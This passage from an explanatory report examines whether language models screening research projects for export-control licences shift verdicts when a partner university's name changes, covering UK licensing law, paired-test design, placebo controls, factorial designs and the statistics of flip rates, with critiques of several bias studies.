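| Is an individual licence needed? Unlisted technology, but a real concern about end use in Riyadh | No | Yes | No |
| Is an individual licence needed? Listed technology, open licences for the EU and US only | No | Yes | No |
| Is an individual licence needed? Listed technology, open licences for all the destinations | No | No | No |

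The models answered no, yes, no. Those answers would be correct if the question was whether the university needed an individual licence, provided that the technology was listed and had no open licence for Saudi Arabia, or that there was a real concern about the Saudi partner's plans. The original prompt asked whether the project's owner "should apply", which allows that reading.

### How different are the two destinations in law?

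The difference between the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia is smaller for some technologies than the June 2026 licence suggests. A separate licence, the *Open General Export Licence (Technology for Dual-Use Items)* (2017), covered a narrower set of technology, including some for telecommunications, and let exporters send it to any country not on a list of exceptions. Saudi Arabia was not on that list, so exporters could at that time send some controlled technology for telecommunications research to Riyadh without an individual application. The Oxford project may well have been research of this kind.

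That list of exceptions would mislead anyone who read it as a ranking of dangerous countries. It included China, Russia and Pakistan. It also included Switzerland, Canada and the United States, which another general authorisation covered, and the EU states, which then needed no licence. A model that had learned to associate exclusion from a licence with risk would wrongly classify Switzerland as risky.

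Saudi Arabia's legal position has also changed over time. *Notice to exporters 2019/16* (2019) lists licences that the government reissued to exclude exports to Saudi Arabia and its coalition partners in the war in Yemen, including one for the return of dual-use items after exhibitions. The government also closed a larger group of licences to new users and created parallel versions with fewer destinations. *NTE 2022/25* (2022) records that in September 2022 the government reopened 26 licences and announced that it no longer needed the parallel versions.

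The technology licence appears to have been part of this group. The update history of *Open general export licence technology for dual-use items* (2013) includes a parallel version from June 2019, which the government later revoked as no longer required. A university registering for the first time might therefore have received different answers in 2018, 2020 and 2023 about sending the same files to the same Saudi partner. The technology licence changed again in December 2025, and the *Notices to exporters* include one dated 14 October 2026 on expanding military and dual-use open licences. The correct answer for a Saudi partner depends on the date, and a model may have been trained on documents from several periods.

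Destinations also matter in American law, which the models cited in their reasons. The Commerce Country Chart, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, has a row for each country and columns for various reasons for control. A mark generally means that an item controlled for that reason needs a licence to go to that country. Hungary has five marks and Indonesia has eleven.

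The June 2026 licence also treats permitted destinations differently. It excludes ten further entries for its newly added countries, so it covers body armour bound for Amsterdam but not for Seoul. It also stops applying if the exporter knows that the items will pass unchanged through a permitted country to one outside the list, unless another licence covers the whole journey. If the Amsterdam group planned to forward Oxford's files to Riyadh, naming only Amsterdam on the record would make the transfer look easier to permit than it was.

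### Legal relevance doesn't rescue the reasons

The law might justify the models' verdicts, but not their reclassifying the technology as dual-use when only the partners had changed. That classification was an answer to the list question, for which the partner's name was a spurious cue.

Amsterdam and Yale are also overseas recipients. If the technology was listed, sending it to either of them required permission, even if an open licence already granted that permission. A model applying the law would have explained that the university could register for the open licence in the Yale and Amsterdam versions but had to apply for an individual licence in the Saudi version. Instead, the models found no export-control issue when the record named Yale or Amsterdam, and the paper describes their verdict as changing from "not controlled" to "controlled". That wording fits a judgment about the technology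 better than one about the type of licence.

The charge of bias therefore seems more likely than not to be right, more because of the reasons than the flip. But the paper only paraphrases the reasons, so they are a fairly weak basis for a firm conclusion. Asking the models the two questions separately would have helped a great deal. For this sort of project, a repeatable flip on the list question would have been an error, and an officer could have checked a flip on the licence question against the open licences in force that week.

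### Hard cases

A sanctioned university is a simple case for the licence question, since sanctions law restricts dealings with it by name. But its name can't put a technology on the control list. The government's combined lists, *UK export control list 2025* (2025), leave out country-specific sanctions legislation, so an officer has to look that up separately. A model that responded to a sanctioned partner with "this technology is controlled" would stop the project for the wrong reason. The mistake matters because the researchers might drop the partner and still believe that their unlisted work needed a licence, or redesign the instrument and keep the partner.

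Military sponsors are harder to judge because a sponsor's identity suggests what the work is for but doesn't establish it. The June 2026 licence deals with this by requiring exporters to ask. They can't use the licence if they know of a prohibited use, such as certain military uses or any use connected with chemical weapons. If they have only grounds for suspicion, they must make all reasonable enquiries and satisfy themselves that the items won't go to such a use.

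An air force among the partners may give the exporter a reason to make enquiries, but the verdict depends on what the air force wants the work for and where it will be used. When ChatGPT-4o reconsidered the Royal Air Force project and cleared it, the reasons it gave did at least concern relevant facts. A screener limited to yes or no can't give a good answer in a case like this until someone has made those enquiries, and "Ask the sponsor about the intended use" would be better than either.

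A partner may also share its name with an organisation on a sanctions list or the US Entity List. The rule then mentions the name but applies to the organisation behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which maintains the Entity List, added 32 entries in September 2025, 23 of them under China. Each entry is listed under a destination and can include addresses. An "Eastern Technology Institute" in Manila that shares its name with a listed institute in Shenyang (both invented) should be checked. Once the address and registration number show that the two are different bodies, the name should no longer affect the verdict.

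Spelling can cause the opposite mistake. The same rule corrected typographical errors in 27 existing entries, 11 under China and nine under Russia. A screener that looked only for exact matches could have missed those organisations. So a near match is a reason to look further, and the lack of an exact match is only weak evidence that a partner is safe.

All of these names would push a model towards "yes". A prestigious host might push it towards "no", if the model took a famous university's reputation as proof that its export controls were in order. Reputation has no bearing on the list question, and for the licence question it is only indirect evidence that the host meets the specific legal requirements. An exporter must register before using the June 2026 licence for the first time, keep records of its exports for at least four years, and complete a questionnaire before an audit. The government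 can suspend an exporter's right to use the licence, so a world-famous university with a suspended registration can't make transfers that a little-known college with a valid one can. The host's compliance office can look up its registration in minutes, so there is little reason to guess from its reputation.

### Should access depend on who is asking?

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues more generally for taking identity into account, because the same request to an AI system can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it and why. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to build a weapon. A system that judges only the content must refuse some researchers or help some would-be attackers.

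Wybitul proposes checking credentials outside the text. A classifier would sort the model's output into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the system would release an answer only to users with the right verification for that category. In the simplest version, most content needs no verification, while high-risk content requires an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. The paper reports no experiment testing this proposal.

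The emphasis on verification explains why a name typed into a project description is weak evidence of safety. By Bayes' rule, a name should shift the odds that a request is harmless by the ratio

P(name | harmless) / P(name | harmful).

A reassuring name is informative only to the extent that it is hard to fake. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of harmless requests come with the name of a respected university. If anyone can type such a name, dishonest applicants will use one just as often, so the name carries no information. If verification stops nine in ten of the impostors, only 9% of harmful requests will carry a verified name, making it ten times as common among harmless requests.

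Applicants have little reason to invent a sanctioned partner, and someone who wanted to hide one would leave it out. So an officer can reasonably start a check when an unverified record names a listed organisation, but shouldn't treat the absence of such a name as clearance. Public grant records like those in the Liverpool experiment are probably more reliable than text from an anonymous user.

Wybitul's argument also doesn't transfer directly to partners. In an access system, the identity that matters is the user's. In export screening, the user is a researcher or compliance officer, and the partner is a third party who may not know about the screening. Verification could confirm that a colleague in Riyadh works at King Saud University, but it would reveal little about what the colleague intends to do with the files and nothing about whether the files contain listed technology.

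Wybitul acknowledges the loss of privacy, the unequal access and the extra friction when the classifier makes mistakes. Unequal access could repeat the problem from the partner test, because a system set up to trust only familiar institutions would delay researchers at less familiar universities even if all their credentials were verified.

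## How do you build a paired test that isolates one detail?

The King Saud University result came from a paired test with only one project. To learn whether a model's verdicts depend on partners' names in general, a tester needs many projects, several names for each kind of partner, control edits, and an analysis that separates bias from random variation. Economists worked out much of this while studying employers, and computer scientists later used similar methods on software.

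### From job applications to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. The researchers randomly gave one résumé of each quality a distinctively African American name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers called back 10.08% of the applicants with White names and 6.70% of those with African American names. Because the names were assigned at random, no other difference between the résumés could explain the gap. Social scientists call this design a correspondence audit.

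In earlier audits, researchers sent pairs of trained people of different races to real job interviews. The two people in a pair also differed in many other ways, and Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that when researchers can afford only a few pairs, one mismatched pair can easily produce the whole result. A partner test with one Saudi and one Dutch university has the same weakness.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It includes invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the answer unchanged, and directional expectation tests, in which an edit should move the answer in a known direction. One invariance test changed place names in tweets about airlines, for example from Cuba to Canada. Three commercial systems for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 7% to 21% of these tests. The tester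 doesn't need to know the correct answer for the original tweet, because the test only compares two outputs.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) focuses on edits that change the correct answer. Experts slightly altered items from ten existing test sets, usually reversing the answer. Models did worse on the altered items than on the originals, by up to 25%. A partner test needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't, because a model that gives every project the same verdict passes all the invariance tests.

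### Writing and running one pair

The tester first writes down the question and its correct answer. For the invented sonar project, the question could be "Does any entry in the attached control list describe technology in this project?" If the model may answer "maybe", the tester has to decide in advance whether that counts as a flag. LLaMA-3.3 answered "maybe" so often in its first run that this decision could determine the result.

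An expert officer then confirms that the swap leaves the correct answer unchanged. The officer should first answer the list question with the partner field hidden, since a person may also react to the name. The officer then looks at both partners and checks whether the answer could depend on them, as it might if a list entry depends on what an item was designed for. The tester should leave such projects out or analyse them separately. For the licence question, the officer has to give a correct answer for each version, because the two may differ.

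In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, a paired test for criminal law. They took 1,100 Chinese court documents, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, and asked models to sentence the defendant. They excluded some crimes from the tests of details that can be legally relevant to them, such as a defendant's occupation when the charge is accepting bribes.

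The tester next edits only the target field. Hu and colleagues had legal experts mark the sentences that contained the detail and replaced only those. In a project record, the partner may also appear outside the partner field. If an abstract refers to "our colleagues in Delft" and the tester removes the Delft university from the partner list, the record contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction. The tester has to change every mention or choose another project.

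The two versions should also have the same form. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a medical system that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They kept the medical story fixed and put the patient's background in a single line, with the same grammar and word count in every version. Their earlier design had mixed up the effect of a patient's limited English with the effect of the line's form. In a partner test, the equivalent precaution is to print a country after every university or after none.

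The tester then gives the model each version in a new conversation, because a model that receives both in one conversation can compare them and detect what changed. The tester can also run the versions in random order to guard against updates to a hosted model, which could otherwise fall between a Monday batch of Dutch versions and a Friday batch of Saudi ones.

Finally, the tester runs the same input several times. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patients through their main model ten times each and compared the runs in pairs. The model made a different decision in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Answers to a vague question, such as whether a project's owner "should apply", may be unstable for the same reason.

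Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't borrow a noise baseline from another study, or even from the same model under other settings. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran themselves, but not in a model hosted by a company. Settings can easily differ even within one study. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency medicine, measured one model's noise through a different hosting service from the one used for the main test, and acknowledges that the resulting baseline is only the closest one available.

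### Adding, replacing and removing are different edits

Alotaibi and colleagues added a university, which also lengthened the partner list. Replacing a partner keeps the list the same length, but if King Saud University replaces Yale, a flip could come from adding the Saudi name or from losing the American one. Removing a partner shortens the list and may turn an international project into a domestic one, which can change the answer to the licence question.

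A tester can isolate the effect of a partner's name by keeping five partners constant and changing only the sixth. Comparing King Saud University with Amsterdam in the sixth place shows the effect of choosing one rather than the other. A version with only the five constant partners shows whether adding a sixth makes a difference.

### One name carries several messages

An institution's name is an imperfect stand-in for its country. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every edit to a text as a compound treatment, because it changes the wording as well as the detail the tester wants to isolate. Replacing "the University of Amsterdam" with "King Saud University" changes the country, but also the number of words, how familiar the name is and whether it contains a royal title.

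Studies of people's names found the same problem. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 judgments of 1,000 names from more than 11,000 respondents in the United States. On average, respondents thought people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically White names. An employer who rejects such a name may therefore be reacting to race, to assumed class or to both. The names lack what the researchers call information equivalence, which holds if learning one fact about a person doesn't change what the reader believes about that person's other traits.

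Names within one group also differ in how strongly people associate them with that group. Gaddis (2017) found that respondents were less likely to see Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Before sending their résumés, Bertrand and Mullainathan showed names to people in public places in Chicago and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were common among African Americans but which many people didn't recognise as Black names.

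A partner test should use several universities for each country, perhaps five or more, and assign them to projects at random. If the verdicts flip for King Saud University but not for four other Saudi universities, the country is a poor explanation. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, where each university is. If the model can't identify a university as Saudi, and the record doesn't state the country, then the country can't have affected the verdict.

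Supplying the facts that a reader might otherwise guess also helps. In one of their five studies, Crabtree and colleagues told respondents which degree the person had. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, but the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. The partner test could have a version that states the new partner's role, for example "will analyse published survey data in its civil hydrology department". If the Saudi name changes verdicts only when the role is missing, the model may be guessing the role. That explanation is much weaker if the effect persists when the role is stated.

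### Controls

A placebo swap exchanges two partners that should be equivalent for the question, such as the University of Amsterdam and Utrecht University. *EQUITRIAGE* offers a model. Its main test changed a patient's gender and first name together. A second version changed only the gender, and a third changed only the name, replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", for example, so that the patient remained a Black woman. If swapping one Dutch university for another flips as many verdicts as swapping it for a Saudi one, and the flips are equally mixed in direction, there is little reason to attribute them to the country.

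A placebo swap can reveal more instability than repeating the same input, because it also detects sensitivity to any change of wording. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference was well within chance. They then applied the same comparison to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

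The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues measured what fraction of the text the original edit had changed and had a model rewrite about the same fraction. They still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the method doesn't erase every effect.

To show that the model treats Saudi partners as suspicious, the tester has to find that the Saudi name moves verdicts towards "yes" more than an equivalent edit does. If the name matters only as much as a paraphrase, the problem is reliability. A university would still have good reason to avoid a screener that changes 14% of its verdicts whenever someone rewrites a sentence.

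The opposite control keeps the partners the same and makes an edit that must change the verdict, such as lowering the sonar's coverage rate below the threshold. The officer first has to check that no other list entry applies to the sonar.

Gardner and colleagues score such edits by contrast consistency, which credits a model for a case only if it answers every version correctly. Suppose each project has four versions: listed and unlisted with a Dutch partner, and listed and unlisted with a Saudi partner. A model that always answers "no" gets two of the four right, so its accuracy is 50% but its contrast consistency is zero. A model that flags every Saudi version and no Dutch ones gets the same scores.

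They also recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's output, so the test set isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses. For ten ordinary language tasks, they found that about a person-week could produce around 1,000 edited items, though this varied greatly. Export-control edits would probably take longer, because an officer has to check each one against the list.

### Which projects to test

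Most flips will come from borderline projects, which fall between topics like medieval poetry, seldom flagged with any partner, and topics like missile guidance, nearly always flagged. If the tester draws projects at random from a university's records, most may be too clear for any name to change the verdict, and the test will miss an effect that matters in the hard cases. It therefore makes sense to include a larger share of borderline projects than the caseload contains, such as those involving instruments that perform just above or below a threshold.

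The tester must correct for the test's larger share of borderline projects when estimating how often the problem occurs in practice. Suppose half of the test projects are borderline, with a flip rate of 20%, and the other half are clear, with a flip rate of 2%. The average flip rate in the test is 11%. If only one in ten projects at the university is borderline, the expected rate there is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%.

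Choosing projects by the model's first verdict can produce what looks like strong bias even when the partner's name has no effect. The Liverpool researchers started with a project that both models had cleared. If a model answers "yes" to a certain type of project 30% of the time, whichever partner is listed, a tester might keep only the projects it cleared (answered "no") with the Dutch partner and then run them with the Saudi one. About 30% would flip to "yes", and none could flip to "no". A tester who wants to start with cleared projects should discard the verdicts used to choose them and run both versions again.

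### Separating a partner's country from its reputation

When two causes go together in the chosen examples, separating them requires other combinations rather than more examples of the same sort. A factorial design includes every combination. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) used one to test whether models favour applicants from prestigious universities or from rich countries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador differ in both prestige and national wealth, so comparing only those two couldn't answer the question. The study added a prestigious university in Mexico, the National Autonomous University (UNAM), and a less prestigious one in the United States, Framingham State University.

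Four models scored otherwise identical applicants from zero to ten in 30 scenarios, including scholarships, research jobs and business loans. With three names for the applicant, this came to 1,440 scores. The averages were as follows.

| | United States | Latin America | Difference by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.758 | UNAM: 7.525 | 0.233 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 | 0.020 |
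| Difference by prestige | 0.291 | 0.078 | |

The prestige effect is +0.185 points (95% confidence interval 0.093 to 0.275), the average of the two differences between the rows. The country effect is +0.126 points (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.218), the average of the two differences between the columns. Both intervals exclude zero, so the data support an average effect of each kind among these four universities. Both effects are small on a ten-point scale and would change a decision only for applicants near the cut-off.

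Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache go further and conclude that prestige is the main cause. They compare UNAM with Framingham State, reasoning that UNAM should score higher if prestige matters more and Framingham State should if country does. UNAM scored 0.058 points higher, but the interval runs from −0.072 to +0.186. The formulas make this the decisive comparison:

- prestige effect = [(MIT + UNAM) − (Framingham + Guayaquil)] / 2
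- country effect = [(MIT + Framingham) − (UNAM + Guayaquil)] / 2
- prestige effect − country effect = UNAM − Framingham

The last line is the first minus the second, so the gap between UNAM and Framingham State measures how much larger the prestige effect is than the country effect. Its interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that prestige matters more than country.

The table also suggests another explanation, that the models simply gave MIT a bonus. UNAM, Framingham State and Guayaquil are within 0.08 points of each other, while MIT is 0.23 points above the next. Prestige made a difference of 0.29 points in the United States but only 0.08 in Latin America. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the gap between those two figures has an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.40, so it is probably more than chance. But with only one university in each cell, nobody can tell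 a bonus for MIT from a general effect of prestige that is stronger in rich countries.

The researchers also had ties to some of the names they tested. Leyva-Vázquez, the first author, is affiliated with the University of Guayaquil, the low-prestige university in this experiment. He also edits the journal used as the low-prestige example in another of the paper's experiments, as editor-in-chief. In that experiment, replacing the journal with *Nature* raised scores by 1.94 points. The paper discloses the editorship and argues that the unflattering result rules out promotion, but its conflict-of-interest statement doesn't mention the university. These ties aren't evidence of error, and the code and data are public, but there would be one less reason for doubt if someone else had chosen the universities and journals.

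### A factorial test for export-control partners

Competing explanations for the King Saud result included a reaction to Saudi Arabia and one to unfamiliar names. The smallest useful test of these explanations uses four types of partner in the fixed slot.

| | Netherlands | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | University of Amsterdam and similar universities | King Saud University and similar universities |
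| Little known | Small Dutch colleges | Small Saudi colleges |

The list question has the same correct answer in all four cells. If the model reacts to the country, both Saudi cells will have more "yes" verdicts than the Dutch ones. If it reacts to unfamiliar names, the little-known colleges will have more "yes" verdicts in both countries. Each cell needs several universities to avoid repeating the problem with MIT. The tester could also add invented universities, which have no reputation to influence the model, with the country printed after each name.

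Adding Uruguay as a third country would help separate the effect of legal status from that of location. The open licence of June 2026 covers most listed dual-use items for Uruguay and the Netherlands but not for Saudi Arabia. A model that applied the licence correctly would treat Uruguay much like the Netherlands on the licence question, unless the item is among the extra exclusions for newly added countries. A model that reacted to any partner outside Europe and North America would treat Uruguay more like Saudi Arabia.

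The tester should try each of these partners with both the original technical detail and an edited one, because a test with only one version would miss cases where the detail affects the answer more for some partners than for others. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied résumé quality as well as the name, and found that a stronger résumé raised callbacks by 30% for White names but by only 9% for African American ones. Similarly, a screener might answer "yes" at a sonar coverage rate of 650 and "no" at 400 when the partner is Dutch, but "yes" to both when the partner is Saudi.

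Two countries, two levels of reputation and two technical versions make eight versions of each project. With 100 projects and five runs of each version, a model gives 4,000 verdicts on the list question, and another 4,000 if the test includes the licence question. The first 4,000 alone would be nearly three times as many as the whole Liverpool study collected. The computing costs little compared with the officer's time, since the officer has to make 200 expert judgments on the list question alone, one for each technical version of each project.

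### Why the flip rate can hide an effect

The flip rate is the simplest result to report, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a model can be seriously biased even when its flip rate is similar to the noise baseline.

Let p₀ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a project with the Dutch partner and p₁ the probability that it answers "yes" with the Saudi one. If the tester runs each version once, the verdicts differ with probability

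p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀).

Running one version twice gives different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the noise baseline for that version. Some algebra then gives

expected flip rate = average of the two noise baselines + (p₁ − p₀)².

The flip rate rises only with the square of the name's effect. Suppose the Saudi partner raises the chance of a "yes" from 30% to 50%. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree 42% of the time for one version and 50% for the other, which gives an average baseline of 46%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 50%, so a 20-point rise in the chance of a "yes" adds only four points to the flip rate.

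Measuring the baseline with the Dutch partner alone can be even more misleading. Suppose the chance of a "yes" (a flag) is 60% with the Dutch partner and 80% with the Saudi one. Two runs of the Dutch version would give different verdicts 48% of the time, while a Dutch run and a Saudi run would differ 44% of the time. The tester would find fewer flips with the swap than without it, even though the Saudi name made a flag much more likely.

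The direction of the flips is more informative. In the example with 30% and 50%, about 35 of every 100 pairs would flip from "no" to "yes" when the Saudi partner replaces the Dutch one, and about 15 would flip the other way. Noise alone would make the two numbers equal on average. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this comparison for employers. Nearly 9% favoured the White applicants and about 3.7% favoured the African American ones. The rest treated both groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back.

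If "maybe" is an allowed answer, there are more types of flip to count. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) studied a similar case, in which models judged whether a passage was neutral or biased towards one of two sides. It counted changes from neutral to biased separately from changes from biased to neutral and tested whether the two were equally common. In a compliance test, a change from "no" to "maybe" could matter as much as a change from "no" to "yes" if a "maybe" also sends the project to an officer.

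### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 projects twice, once with a Dutch partner and once with a Saudi partner, and asks the list question each time. The verdict stays the same in 86 pairs. In 12, it changes from "no" with the Dutch partner to "yes" with the Saudi one, and in 2 it changes from "yes" to "no".

The flip rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 22%. The Saudi version has ten more "yes" verdicts than the Dutch version, a net shift of ten percentage points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 17.

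The exact McNemar test gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the partner had no effect. It leaves out the 86 pairs that stayed the same. Under that assumption, each of the 14 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of 12 or more going in a given direction is (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384, or about 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally strong imbalance in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.013.

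The same calculation shows how much evidence other results would provide.

| Flips from "no" to "yes" | Flips from "yes" to "no" | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |

A single flip can't show that the detail pushes judgments in one direction, because any flip has to go one way or the other. Six flips, all in the same direction, are the fewest that bring p below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The row with 8 flips one way and 6 the other has the same total as the row with 12 and 2, so a tester who reported only the flip rate would describe them identically.

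The placebo swap matters because a low p-value shows only that exchanging these partners moved verdicts in one direction, not that the country was the reason. Suppose exchanging Amsterdam for Utrecht in the same projects flips five verdicts to "yes" and four to "no". The net shift is then one point for the placebo, compared with ten for the Saudi partner. If the two sets of runs are independent, the nine-point difference has an interval from just below 0 to about 18. That would be fairly good evidence that the Saudi swap has more effect than the placebo, but the tester would need more projects to be confident.

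One hundred pairs is also a small sample for finding an effect of this size. If the true rates were 12% and 2%, the test would reach p < 0.05 only about 73% of the time, so a second tester could repeat the work perfectly and still fail to confirm the result.

### Repeated runs, related pairs and many comparisons

With one run per version, the test can show that names shift verdicts on average, but identifying the projects in which they do requires repeated runs. If a model flagged the Oxford project in one of ten runs with Amsterdam and in eight of ten with King Saud University, the probability of so large a difference by chance would be about 0.005. That would be strong evidence that the name mattered for that project, but not evidence about other projects.

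Repeated runs also let the tester compare probabilities instead of single verdicts. Yang and colleagues point out that a drop from 95% to 85% "yes" seldom appears as a flipped verdict. Running many projects ten or twenty times each can detect the drop. If the model's owner provides its internal probabilities, the tester can compare those directly.

If a university plans to run its screener several times and take the majority verdict, the test should do the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority of five runs removed 39% of the noise for their main model, with an interval from 18% to 64%. Majority voting won't remove a consistent reaction to a name, however, and may make that reaction more visible.

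Runs of the same project aren't independent evidence about models' behaviour in general, even if each run names a different partner. The 100 pairs in the earlier example, with 12 flips towards "yes" and two towards "no", could have come from 20 projects with five Saudi universities each. If three borderline projects accounted for all 12 flips towards "yes" and a fourth for the two towards "no", only four projects would have shifted, and a test by project would give p ≈ 0.63.

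For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues group their results by patient, and Hu and colleagues by court document. A simple way to group results by project is to calculate one net shift for each project and analyse those shifts. Another is the cluster bootstrap. The tester repeatedly draws whole projects at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results gives the confidence interval. The same method can compare the Saudi swap with the placebo if each draw keeps a project's Saudi and placebo results together.

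A tester who compares many countries or models is likely to find some significant differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one has p < 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the 20 would then need p < 0.0025, and the invented result of 12 flips against two would not pass.

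The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / the number of comparisons. That result and all those before it count as discoveries, and on average no more than about 5% of such discoveries should be false. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) estimated their noise baseline at about 5% from 300 trivially edited pairs, then applied the correction to 330 tests.

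Hu and colleagues instead tested whether a model had more significant results than chance would produce. They tested 96 altered details, of which about ten should reach p < 0.1 by chance, and calculated how likely the actual number was by chance. This can show that a model is biased in some respect without identifying which results are real. The calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, which is doubtful because many of them use the same court documents, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

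As Gardner and colleagues explain, contrast sets can reveal that a model fails, but a test with no flips can't confirm that the model is right about all untested cases. Even for cases like those in the test, finding no flips in 100 independent pairs is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 3%, or 30 projects in a caseload of 1,000.

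## How far do names and institutions move other high-stakes judgments?

Without a larger partner test, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models made other decisions, such as whom to interview or how to rate a scientific paper, and researchers varied a name, an institution or a country. Few of these experiments meet both conditions that would make them most like a compliance judgment: the model answers yes or no under a stated rule, and the record already contains the facts that should settle the answer.

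### Eleven models and ten kinds of decision

Basu and Chakraborty covered the widest range of decisions. In February 2026 they gave eleven models short invented cases from ten fields, using a method they call ICE-GUARD. Each case had two versions. A demographic swap turned "James Smith" into "Jamal Washington", for example, and an authority swap turned a Harvard Medical School study into one from a community college. A framing swap changed the wording but not the facts, so a 95% survival rate became a 5% death rate.

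Authority swaps flipped 5.8% of verdicts on average, framing swaps 5.0% and demographic swaps 2.2%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have concentrated too narrowly on demographics. The fields differed a great deal, however:

| Decision | Authority | Framing | Demographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: buy, hold or sell | 22.6% | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| Hiring: interview | 10.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
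| Content moderation: removal | 6.5% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Insurance: claim approval | 5.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Healthcare: treatment priority | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Lending: loan approval | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Criminal justice: sentence | 2.8% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Legal: merit of a case | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Education: admission | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Customer service: escalation | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

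Without finance, the average falls to 3.9% for authority swaps and 3.3% for framing swaps. The finance figures also come from few cases. The benchmark contains 3,000, but in the main test, where models gave only a decision and a brief reason, each model received about 300, or ten for each combination of field and swap. The 22.6% is consistent with 24 flips in 106 pairs. If all the models received the same ten finance cases, a few unusual ones could have produced most of those flips, and the published interval of 15.7% to 31.5% would be too narrow.

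The one finance case that Basu and Chakraborty print gives another reason to doubt their figures for authority cues. It lists a company's revenue, profit margin and growth, then adds that someone rates its shares a strong buy. That person is JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector in one version and a retail investor with a blog in the other. Basu and Chakraborty treat the source as irrelevant, but the recommendation is part of the evidence, and its value depends partly on who made it. A model that moves from "buy" to "hold" when the blogger replaces the analyst may be weighing the evidence sensibly. The figures therefore probably combine the effects of spurious cues with those of details that deserve some weight.

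Most of the averages are also close to the noise baseline of about 5%, which Basu and Chakraborty measured by changing only punctuation or a single word. Changing a person's apparent race even flipped fewer verdicts than these trivial edits did. One explanation is that a single baseline doesn't suit all the models. Overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each changed four verdicts in 300 pairs. If trivial edits alone flipped 5% of their verdicts, we would expect about 15 flips from each model, and the chance of four or fewer would be below one in a thousand.

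The true baseline for those two models must be lower, so even their few flips might be reactions to the swaps. Qwen3-32B's 23 flips would come up about 3% of the time with a 5% baseline, which is unremarkable for the highest of eleven results, and its own baseline may be higher than 5%. Without a separate baseline for each model, we can't tell which models responded more to the swaps than to a changed comma.

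Basu and Chakraborty describe a second control that could have helped. For each case, they would make 20 random word substitutions and count a "win" if the real swap flipped the verdict more often than the substitutions did. A win rate above 55% would confirm a systematic effect. But under the formula as printed, a case can count as a win only if the real swap flipped its verdict, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate. Even finance, with a flip rate of 22.6%, could not have passed. They report no win rates.

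(They also write that no model's worst result was for demographic swaps. Their own table has an exception, GPT-OSS-120B, with two demographic flips in 100 pairs and one flip each for authority and framing.)

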